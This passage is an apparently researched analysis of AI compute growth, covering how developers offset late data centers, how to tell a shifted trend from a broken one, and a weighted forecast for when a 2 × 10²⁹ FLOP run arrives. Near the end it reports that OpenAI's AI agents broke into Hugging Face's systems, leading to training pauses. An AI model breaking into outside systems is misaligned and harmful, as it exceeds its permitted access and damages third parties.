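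Developers can also move chips from serving customers to training. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic had a smaller share to move. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to a calculation from its stock-market filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

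That compute is also very profitable. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion serving customers in those six months and took in $16.3 billion, almost $7 for each dollar spent. It said customers wanted more than it could supply. A developer in that position would lose a lot of revenue by moving chips from customers to training, so it would probably take them from experiments first.

### Compute that changes hands

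A developer can also take a larger share of existing compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still less than half.

If the three companies raised their share to half of the world's compute, they would have 1.7 to 2.5 times as much as they do now. With compute growing fourfold a year, that would cover a delay of four to eight months. But their share is already rising even without a delay, which leaves less room to offset one. If their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, the rate Epoch AI reported in November 2026, they will reach half between early 2027 and early 2028.

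Most other AI compute belongs to companies with their own plans for it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google assigned about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Meta used a large part of its own to choose which posts and ads to show. To get this compute, AI developers have to offer the owners more than it is worth to them in these uses. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent by May 2026, and Epoch thinks the most likely reason is buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

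The largest known transfer of compute between rivals is Anthropic's May 2026 agreement to use all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 276,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that Anthropic started using it on 1 June, less than a month after the announcement. The site's capacity was almost half of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025. It added 23 percent to the roughly 1.19 million H100-equivalents Anthropic had at that point, which is nearly two months of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

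Anthropic said the chips it rented in SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center would serve subscribers, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. It did not present the deal as a way to train larger models, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that it doubled some usage limits at the same time. But if Anthropic would otherwise have served those customers on its own chips, the rental left more of its own chips for training.

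Renting at short notice is expensive. Anthropic will pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). That price covers Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Dividing it by Colossus 1's capacity alone gives about $6.20 an hour for each H100-equivalent, at least twice the $1.50 to $3.00 that Epoch assumed for comparable chips at MiniMax and Z.ai, but this overstates the premium.

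Anthropic's total spending also shows the cost of covering a shortage. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute spending for the quarter. Anthropic said comparable compute costs significantly less under its long-term contracts. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, although $2.0 billion of charges for a donation program also contributed.

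Developers can also lose rented compute. By November, Anthropic had expanded the SpaceX agreements to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Many training runs last longer than 90 days, so planning one around chips that a competitor can withdraw is risky.

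Planned capacity can also change hands before it is built. OpenAI had planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 gigawatts, but decided by April 2026 to put that capacity at other sites. Epoch AI reported that Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt project with the same builder, Crusoe. In June, Epoch AI expected the project to reach 740,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027 and 1.5 million in November. A forecaster counting OpenAI's plans would have to remove this expansion from Abilene, but one projecting the world's compute stock should keep it.

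### Several sites, older chips and lower precision

Splitting a run across several sites helps when a developer has enough chips but no single site can hold the run. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, according to Epoch and EPRI. Google has more to gain from this than a company with one dominant campus. In Epoch AI's data for mid-June 2026, 14 working Google sites have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in total, nearly six times the capacity of the largest site. Google needs most of these chips for other work, but a late building at one site would not by itself limit the size of its largest run.

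Some companies have trouble linking their data centers. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites because of communication delays and mismatched chips. Colossus 1 has a mix of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to the trade publication Capacity. These problems affect serving customers less than training, since each customer request can run at one site on one kind of chip. A developer can therefore move customer requests to its older or more scattered hardware and train on the newest.

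Keeping older chips in service adds little when new ones arrive on time. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, so the older chips were at most 22 percent of the new total. They matter much more if the new chips are late, because the developer then has only the older ones. They are less useful if power is late. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves about 40 percent a year, so two-year-old chips need about twice as much electricity for the same work, and a developer short of power may do better to replace them.

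Training in lower numerical precision also lets each chip do more operations per second. For the H800, a version of the H100 sold in China, Epoch uses peaks of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit, about 1.5 times as much. In its 2024 power estimate, Epoch assumed that switching to 8-bit would double efficiency. MiniMax-M2 was the only model in Epoch's study of MiniMax and Z.ai that trained in 8-bit, so at least those two companies could have trained more of their models that way.

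Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training may raise the training-compute figure by more than it improves the model, because an 8-bit operation is less precise but still counts as one FLOP. The H100-equivalent already measures chips by their 8-bit speed, so a forecaster who uses that speed to convert a stock of H100-equivalents into training compute has already assumed the switch and can't add its gain again.

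### Buying from other suppliers and generating power on site

AI developers can take some measures in advance to shorten a delay, such as buying chips from several suppliers. This partly protects Anthropic from a late Nvidia generation. At the end of 2025, it had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at its Indiana campus, more than 40 percent of its estimated total. Its contracts since then are spread even more widely. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion in contracts, about half of it for Google's TPUs, and the first chips from AMD are due in 2027.

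A second supplier helps only if the developer has already signed the contract and adapted its software. Anthropic says it buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in the first year of a delay it can use little beyond what it has already ordered. A second supplier also doesn't help when the shortage is at TSMC, which makes both suppliers' chips.

On-site gas plants avoid the wait for a grid connection, and at least three of OpenAI's seven US Stargate sites planned to use them. These three sites have 5.4 of the project's more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, although one of them, Abilene, also uses the grid. Epoch expects such choices to save time but raise costs. A developer can do the same at every new site if it can get turbines, permits and gas, but trouble getting each of these has delayed AI campuses.

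### One-time and repeatable gains

The formula for a one-time delay, turned around, gives the length of delay that a gain in training compute covers. With fourfold annual growth,

months covered = 12 × log(gain) ÷ log(4)

| Measure | Gain in compute | Delay covered | Can the developer repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the run from 4 to 6 months | 1.5× | 3.5 months | Once more, to about 8.6 months |
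| Double the share of chips used for the run | 2× | 6 months | Only while other uses have chips to give up |
| Switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic | 1.5–2× | 4–6 months | No, unless training works at still lower precision |
| Raise the three companies' share of world compute to half | 1.7–2.5× | 4–8 months | Hardly, since little would remain |
| Rent a site the size of Colossus 1 (Anthropic) | 1.2× | 2 months | While rivals have capacity to rent |

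The gains multiply, so the months of compute growth they provide add up. But each of the first four has a limit, and a developer that reaches it has to stay there to keep the gain.

Using other suppliers and on-site power has no such limit. These measures shorten the delay at each expansion, so they can keep helping as long as the supply of chips and turbines grows. A forecaster who expects delays at every expansion should therefore give them more weight than longer runs, even though a longer run has a larger effect in the first year.

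### A cluster one year late

Suppose a developer has 400,000 H100-equivalents and expects a new cluster in January to bring the total to 1.6 million. That increase is close to OpenAI's growth in 2025. If the cluster arrives a year late, the developer has a quarter of the compute it planned for that year.

If a developer normally uses half of its chips to serve customers, 35 percent for experiments and 15 percent for a final training run that lasts four months, one such run uses 5 percent of its compute over a year. That is 10 percent of its research compute, which matches OpenAI's figure for 2024. Outside those four months, the run's chips are used for experiments.

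The planned run would have used 240,000 chips for four months, or 960,000 chip-months. The table shows how much of this compute the developer can recover if it first lengthens the run and then takes chips from experiments.

| | Chips on the run | Months | Compute, as a share of plan | Chips for experiments | Chips for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 240,000 | 4 | 100% | 560,000 | 800,000 |
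| Cluster late, nothing else changes | 60,000 | 4 | 25% | 140,000 | 200,000 |
| Run lasts six months | 60,000 | 6 | 38% | 140,000 | 200,000 |
| Run also gets 30% of chips | 120,000 | 6 | 75% | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Run also gets 40% of chips | 160,000 | 6 | 100% | 40,000 | 200,000 |

The longer run recovers a factor of 1.5 and the larger share a factor of 2.7, which together make up the missing factor of 4. The training-compute data for this model would therefore show no sign of the shortfall.

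If the developer takes all the extra chips for the larger run from experiments, it has 40,000 left for experiments for six months. That is 71 percent fewer than it would have had without the larger run and 7 percent of what it had planned. If it splits the cut in proportion between experiments and customers, each loses 29 percent of its chips, which leaves 99,000 for experiments and 141,000 for customers. Even if the larger run takes no chips from customers, they get only a quarter of what the developer had planned for them, so it would have to give up much of its expected sales growth.

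The developer could rent 100,000 H100-equivalents for those six months instead of making the cut. That would cost about $1.3 billion at $3 an hour each, or $2.7 billion at $6.20. The developer would need an owner willing to rent them out, and Colossus 1 is the only well-documented transfer of that size between rivals.

If the run starts in January as planned, it ends two months late, which reduces the recovery. At fourfold annual growth, the trend rises 1.26-fold in two months, so the finished run uses only about 79 percent of the trend compute for its end date. The developer avoids this shortfall if it learns of the delay early enough to start in November on the chips it already has.

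Suppose the late cluster arrives the following January, and each later cluster is also a year behind the original schedule. The developer's chip stock is still a quarter of what it planned, but it is again growing fourfold a year. If the developer keeps using 40 percent of its chips for six-month runs, its training compute stays on the old trend. Experiments get 160,000 chips during the second year's run, slightly more than the 140,000 they would have had in the first year if the run had not changed. The developer can keep covering a one-time delay this way as long as it accepts a smaller share of chips for experiments.

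The developer can't fully make up for a delay that grows to two years. Its chip stock would then be a sixteenth of plan, and it would need another factor of 4. Lengthening the run from six months to 8.6 gives 1.4, and putting every remaining chip on it gives 2.5. Together these give about 3.6, which is still short of 4 and leaves no compute for experiments or customers.

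## Judging whether a trend has shifted or broken

If a cluster is late, the developer can train for longer and take chips from experiments, so the delay may not appear in training-compute data for a year. Data on sites and spending show delays sooner, but they can also go flat when nothing is late. A forecaster who sees a flat stretch has to decide whether to move the old curve later or lower its growth factor.

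### Setting the test in advance

The test has three steps:

1. Fit the trend only to data from before the suspected delay. Later data would pull the line down and hide part of the slowdown.
2. Write down what recovery would look like, as a size and the latest date by which it should arrive.
3. When new results come in, measure how far they are behind the old trend.

The distance is easiest to compare in months:

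months behind = date a size is reached − date the old trend reaches that size

If the gap closes, builders have caught up. If it stays the same from one record to the next, the trend has shifted. If it keeps widening, the trend has broken.

Without a deadline, a forecaster can always say that recovery from a shortfall is still coming. The deadline must also allow for errors in the dates. Epoch AI allows three months of error on each record-setting date, so if the errors are independent, the difference between two such dates is uncertain by about 3 × √2 ≈ 4 months. An apparent two-month widening of the gap may therefore be only dating error.

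Two readings that show the same delay are also not enough to conclude that a trend has shifted rather than broken. The supercomputer record was about 3.5 years behind its old trend in both 2020 and 2022, which looked like a shift, but by 2026 it was 6.5 years behind.

### Why records look flat between jumps

The record for the largest site stays the same until a bigger one opens, so its graph rises in steps. In the series Epoch AI published in June 2026, the record for computing capacity stood at 100,000 H100-equivalents from 2 September 2024 until 17 February 2025, when xAI's Colossus 1 doubled in size. A forecaster checking the record on 16 February would have seen no growth for five and a half months.

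Every month without a new record adds a month to the gap, which is therefore widest just before a jump. Forecasters should measure it on the days when records fall. They can also work out how long a wait a jump of a given size justifies:

ordinary wait = doubling time × log₂(size of the jump)

If the record doubles every seven months, a twofold jump justifies a seven-month wait and a fourfold jump justifies fourteen.

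Another check is to look at the sites below the largest one, since several sites rarely stop growing at once. The table ranks the sites in the June data, including the openings Epoch expected.

| Date | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | Fifth-largest site |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 300,000 | 110,000 |
| End of June 2026 | 820,000 | 510,000 |
| End of June 2027 | 1,100,000 | 890,000 |
| 1 January 2028 | 3,700,000 | 1,500,000 |

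The fifth-largest site grew 4.6-fold in the year to June 2026, but the June data project only 1.7-fold growth in the next year, so the expected lull is not limited to the largest site. The figures in the later rows are probably too low, though, because Epoch AI adds a planned data center only once construction has started, and smaller sites can open within a year or two of starting construction.

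### The record for computing capacity

Epoch AI got its growth factor of 3.3 a year, a doubling every seven months, by fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale to about ten past records. To see how much data errors could matter, it randomly altered the sizes and dates 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. The middle 90 percent of the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year.

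In June, Epoch expected no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, it expected a return to trend as a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana filled up. The last column of the table compares each expected record with Epoch's trend line.

| Expected date | Site | H100-equivalents | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
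| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 2 months ahead |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | 7 months behind |
| November 2027 | Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 3 months behind |
| January 2028 | Hyperion | 3.7 million | 4 months behind |

Just before Goodnight opens, the record would have gone unbroken for 15 months and would be about 13 months behind trend. Six weeks later it would be only three months behind. "Return to trend" here means returning to the range of ordinary variation. Epoch's 90 percent range for mid-November 2027 has an upper limit of 6.4 million H100-equivalents, which implies a lower limit of about 3.3 million, so Cedar Rapids would just fall within the range.

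Part of the June forecast has come true. Colossus 2 opened its expansion in June, and in November Epoch AI still called it the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity.

The long flat stretch may also be shorter than the June data suggest. In September, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would expand from 946 to 1,531 megawatts of IT power in late February 2027. At today's computing capacity per megawatt, the site would then reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, within a month of when the old trend would have reached that level. February 2027 is therefore the first useful checkpoint. If the expansion is late, the record would stay flat until autumn, as the June data suggest, and that delay alone would not mean the trend had broken.

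### The record for power

The record in the September series, which measures IT power, has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024 (90 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7), doubling about every ten months. Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in capacity by the 2.3-fold growth in power gives an efficiency improvement of about 1.4-fold a year, which matches the trend in chip efficiency.

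Epoch identified five future records. The table compares them with a line fitted to the same six past records that Epoch used.

| Expected date | Site | IT power (MW) | Old trend (MW) | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,270 | 3 |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 1,700 | 2 |
| January 2028 | Hyperion | 1,676 | 3,430 | 10 |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle | 1,925 | 4,070 | 11 |
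| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 4,630 | 10 |

Epoch AI tested these points for a break by fitting two lines with different slopes to all eleven records, measured and projected. It compared this model with a single line using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The two-slope model scored better by 6.8 points. In that model, growth slowed from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year exactly where the measured records end and the projected ones begin.

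The months-behind column suggests a one-time delay instead. The gap opens during 2027, when the record barely moves, and then stays at 10 or 11 months. From January to May 2028 the expected record grows at an annual rate of 2.3-fold, the same as before. But the three 2028 sites open within five months of one another, and Epoch allows six months of error on each date in this series, so these dates can't show whether the trend has shifted or broken.

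Epoch calls the evidence for a slowdown weak. It fitted the trend to only six past records, and in two of those New Carlisle broke its own record. When Epoch randomly varied the power and dates of the six records, estimated growth ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year, and at the low end all five future sites were on trend. The dataset might also be missing a large site outside the United States, which would make the record look later than it is. However, Epoch reviewed the sites it knew of and concluded in June that the record for computing capacity was unlikely to grow faster than its trend through 2028.

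The first of the five dates, 19 October, has passed, and Epoch's November ranking lists New Carlisle at the forecast 1,037 megawatts. The ranking doesn't show whether new images confirmed the opening, so it is only mild evidence that the site was on time.

### Dates that would separate a shift from a break

If Cedar Rapids reaches 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, the trend could have either shifted or broken, and only later records would show which. In both of the table's scenarios, the record reaches 3.5 million on that date, three months behind. It then either resumes growing 3.3-fold a year (a shift) or slows to 2.1-fold (a break). The slower rate combines Epoch's 1.5-fold annual growth in power with a 1.4-fold annual improvement in chip efficiency.

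| Size of the record | Old trend | Shifted trend | Broken trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | August 2027 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| 7 million | March 2028 | June 2028 | October 2028 |
| 14 million | October 2028 | January 2029 | September 2029 |

A shifted trend and a broken one would reach 7 million only four months apart, which is about the size of the error in comparing two dates. They would reach 14 million eight months apart, so a forecaster probably can't be confident which has happened until early 2029. A site of 14 million by January 2029 would confirm a shift. If no site has come close to that size by that spring, the trend has broken.

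Construction gives an earlier hint of whether the trend has shifted or broken. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would hold about 5 million H100-equivalents in May 2028 if its chips were as efficient as those expected at Hyperion. That is five months behind the old trend, and no known site is expected to reach 7 million by June. A 7-million site would need roughly 3 gigawatts of IT power. The fastest builders have taken about a year from breaking ground to one gigawatt, so if no one has started on a 3-gigawatt site by the middle of 2027, the shifted path can't be met in mid-2028.

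Slower growth in the largest single sites may matter less for AI progress than it appears to. Developers can split a training run across campuses, although this is uncommon today and has happened only for runs below the largest scale. Operators may also divide one large campus among several customers and training runs.

### Testing the forecast of September 2025

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Edelman and Ho, forecast that longer lead times would slow the growth of AI companies' compute. The forecast is now old enough for a first check, but it said only that the slowdown would come "soon" and gave no date for its first signs. The closest it comes to a testable figure is its starting point, when OpenAI's compute stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. Edelman and Ho expected growth to fall from that rate.

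Spending has risen faster than that. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At 2.2-fold growth, the $13 billion annual pace of mid-2025 would have reached about $29 billion by mid-2026.

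However, spending and compute can grow at different rates, and the difference has already affected the forecast. Edelman and Ho took their 2.2 from OpenAI's spending and applied it to its stock of chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since disclosed data center power of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Each year, power roughly tripled and computing capacity, helped by better chips, grew about fourfold.

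To convert spending into compute, a forecaster has to allow for prices:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Chips' compute per dollar has typically grown about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, tripling spending buys 3.9 times as much compute, and quadrupling it buys 5.2 times. But rental prices had risen about 30 percent by May 2026. If everything cost 30 percent more, the same spending would buy only 2.3 and 3.1 times as much. Actual growth is probably in between, because long-term contracts protect buyers from some price rises. Even the low figure for OpenAI is no lower than the 2.2 that Edelman and Ho started from, so the slowdown had not appeared by late 2026.

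Capital spending by the big cloud companies is an even less reliable guide to compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that part of it goes to data center leases, power contracts and maintaining existing systems. Spending can rise well before any new chips are running and keep rising while deliveries are late.

OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2026 would be a better test. If its compute grows 2.2-fold during the year and its chips become 1.4 times as efficient, its capacity would rise from 1.9 to about 3 gigawatts. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI in May were for 5 to 6 gigawatts. A figure near 3 would support Edelman and Ho's projected slowdown, while one above 5 would mean the slowdown has not begun.

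The argument that investors would hold back until they had seen what each expansion earned may have been early rather than wrong. In 2026 the earnings came quickly, so investors had little reason to wait. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. The argument would apply again if revenue growth slowed.

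### Training compute since 2025

Many AI forecasts depend most on training compute, but it has become the hardest series to check. The trend up to 2024 is a good baseline because Epoch AI found similar growth among notable models overall, the ten largest models at any time, and large language models.

There is little recent data to check projections against. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that since early 2025 it had had limited data on closed models, which their developers don't release for others to run. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is still one of the largest training runs with a published estimate. In early December 2026, the ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included tests of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra but no estimate of the compute used to train any 2026 model. When recent models are missing from a graph, the trend looks the same as if growth had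 stopped.

Forecasters can instead ask whether an on-trend run was physically possible. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents running at 40 percent utilization for 145 days, could perform

1.1 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 145 × 86,400 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

One site could have finished an on-trend run by about November 2026, but only if the run used every chip there, and xAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

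A year later, one site would no longer be enough to stay on trend. The trend reaches about 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-November 2027. A run of 8.6 months, about the longest that makes economic sense, would produce 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP on Colossus 2 at its present size, or 1.6 × 10²⁸ if the February expansion arrives on time. Developers would have to combine sites to make up the difference. If the record size for a single site stays flat, it would therefore be most likely to slow the growth of training compute in late 2027.

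### Slowdowns that late hardware did not cause

A real change in the training compute trend may have nothing to do with late deliveries. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. OpenAI apparently got better results from extra reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, than from a larger initial training run. A lack of chips did not cause the drop, since OpenAI's compute stock grew about fourfold that year, but someone tracking only its flagship models would have seen a broken trend.

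Epoch AI expects training runs to reach the limit on run length around 2027, which could slow the growth of training compute. The record for single sites may also be flat that year, so if growth slows then, forecasters should check how long the latest runs lasted before blaming late data centers.

Growth would also slow once the leading developers had no more compute to take from others. Epoch AI estimates that maintaining fourfold growth after that would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The large cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70 percent a year. This slowdown would be a lasting break in the trend, even if every chip and transformer arrived on time.

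Financing has not yet been the limit on compute growth. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt for Anthropic's TPU systems, of which $4.5 billion has no guarantee from Broadcom, according to Epoch AI. Lenders charged 8.5 percent on that part and 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed part. The guarantee may explain only part of the difference, because the unguaranteed lenders also get repaid last. Broadcom and the lenders describe the deal as the start of a program to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

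The big cloud companies have less room to fund their spending from their own income. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If lenders lost confidence, interest rates on unguaranteed debt would probably rise and construction would start on fewer new sites, a year or more before the records went flat.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came from safety concerns, not late hardware. After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September the Associated Press reported a second pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. At fivefold annual growth, a two-week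 pause lowers the trend by about 6 percent, too little to see in the data. An open-ended pause, or one repeated after every incident, could lower the growth factor even if every chip arrived on time.

These causes show up in different places, so forecasters can often tell them apart by checking several series at once.

| Cause | Where it appears first | What can keep growing |
|---|---|---|
| Late hardware | Opening dates of sites | Orders and spending commitments |
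| A choice to train a smaller model | Training compute of one developer | That developer's compute stock |
| Runs at their longest useful length | Training compute of several developers | Number of chips per run |
| No more compute to take from others | Compute stock of the leading developers | World stock, at its own pace |
| Tighter financing | Interest rates and construction starts | Sites already being built |
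| A safety pause | Training schedules and release dates | Compute stock and site openings |

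## Building an adjusted forecast step by step

Data through 2026 can't show whether the growth trend in AI compute has shifted or broken, so a forecast must give some weight to both possibilities. The example here estimates when a training run will first reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030.

### Five dates from one starting value

The largest run with a published estimate is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. The target is 400 times as large, so with an annual growth factor of g:

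years needed = log(400) ÷ log(g)

| Scenario | Calculation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth | log(400) ÷ log(5) = 3.7 years | March 2029 |
| Fourfold growth | log(400) ÷ log(4) = 4.3 years | November 2029 |
| Fourfold growth, one delay of a year | 4.3 + 1 = 5.3 years | November 2030 |
| Fourfold growth, three-month slip in every planned year | 4.3 × 15 ÷ 12 = 5.4 years | December 2030 |
| 2.5-fold growth | log(400) ÷ log(2.5) = 6.5 years | January 2032 |

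The one-year delay and the recurring slip give almost the same date here, but for a run ten times larger, the recurring slip would give a date six months later than the one-year delay.

The 2.5-fold scenario uses the growth rate of chip sales, measured in computing performance. The large cloud companies have raised their spending about 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5. Training compute would grow at this rate if developers stopped lengthening their runs and stopped taking a larger share of the world's chips.

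### How reliable the starting value is

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on information about its predecessor, Grok 3, and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, those hours could produce 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the published estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ implies 57 percent utilization, above the usual 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent utilization, the forecast would start from 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the fourfold date would move three months later.

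The error could be larger. Epoch AI labels each estimate in its *AI models* database as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Even an error of a factor of 3 would move the fourfold date nine and a half months earlier or later.

Newer starting values are guesses. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) put the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming that a company could devote 300 megawatts of chips to pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for three months. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt (2026) first guessed 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos from Anthropic's total compute, then lowered it to perhaps 5 × 10²⁶.

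Fourfold growth a year from Grok 4 would have reached 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by April 2026. If both guesses apply to about that month, Nesov's figure is on trend and Greenblatt's revised one is nine months behind. Neither guess is based on a disclosure from Anthropic, so Grok 4 remains the better starting point.

### The hardware such a run needs

The fourfold date can be checked against the number of chips required. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. For a run of 8.6 months (about 2.26 × 10⁷ seconds) at 40 percent utilization:

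2 × 10²⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.26 × 10⁷) ≈ 11 million H100-equivalents

The run would need 22 million in 16-bit arithmetic. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site that Epoch expects by January 2028, would have 3.7 million. If the single-site record then grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach 11 million in December 2028, in time for a run that ends in August 2029. If it grew only 2.1-fold a year, the run would end in March 2030. A developer could finish sooner by combining sites.

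A developer also needs chips for customers and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that stock grew fourfold a year, 11 million chips would be 10 percent of it by the end of 2028. The share would be 24 percent with threefold growth and 41 percent with 2.5-fold growth. With fourfold growth, the November 2029 date would be fairly easy to meet, while 2.5-fold growth would require a developer to commit two-fifths of its chips to one run for nearly nine months.

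Cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. A run with 400 times as much compute would cost about $35 billion in late 2029 if price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone.

Nesov estimates the compute of future models from the power companies might have. His figures are 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2027 model, 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028, 8 × 10²⁸ for 2029, 10²⁹ for 2030 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ for 2031. He reaches about 2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, later than the fourfold date, partly because he assumes three months of pretraining throughout and leaves out later training stages. A six-month run in 2030 would reach 2 × 10²⁹ a year earlier.

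However, his series assumes that a leading company will have 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which is close to what companies say they will build. A forecaster should lower that figure to account for expected delays. Faster chip deliveries would not solve the shortage of new training data that Nesov expects, which would force developers to repeat data about four times when training a 2031 model.

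### Weighting the scenarios

The fourfold baseline already includes the ordinary delays of past years and the slowdown that will come when training runs stop lengthening, which Epoch AI expects around May 2027. If training compute grew fivefold a year until then and 3.6-fold a year afterward, a run would reach the target around October 2029, about a month before the fourfold date. A forecaster who starts from fourfold growth should therefore not deduct anything more for this slowdown.

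The weights below are judgments. The first column covers late hardware and spending, and the second adds supply surprises and workarounds.

| Scenario | Before surprises and workarounds | Final weight | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth | 0% | 10% | March 2029 |
| Fourfold growth | 30% | 30% | November 2029 |
| One delay of a year | 25% | 15% | November 2030 |
| Slip in every planned year | 15% | 15% | December 2030 |
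| 2.5-fold growth | 20% | 20% | January 2032 |
| Spending levels off | 10% | 10% | Around the end of 2035 |

Chip supply beat most forecasts from 2023 to 2025, so the adjusted forecast shifts 10 percentage points of probability from fourfold to fivefold growth. It shifts another 10 from the one-year delay to fourfold growth, because developers can often work around a single delay. The probability of a recurring slip stays the same, because developers can't repeat most workarounds.

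Evidence on how many chips developers can spare for training is mixed. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents for customers grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, which could free some chips. But it estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply.

In the last scenario, growth is 2.5-fold until the end of 2028 and then falls to 1.5-fold, about what a flat budget would buy as chips improve. Developers might also decide that larger runs are not worth the money, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. Earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

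Each scenario's date is also uncertain, because the starting value could be wrong and delays won't be exactly three or twelve months. Treating each date as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of six months, gives the chance that a run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of each year. The last scenario adds nothing to these chances before 2033.

| By the end of | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% |
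| 2029 | 29% |
| 2030 | 58% |
| 2031 | 79% |
| 2032 | 89% |

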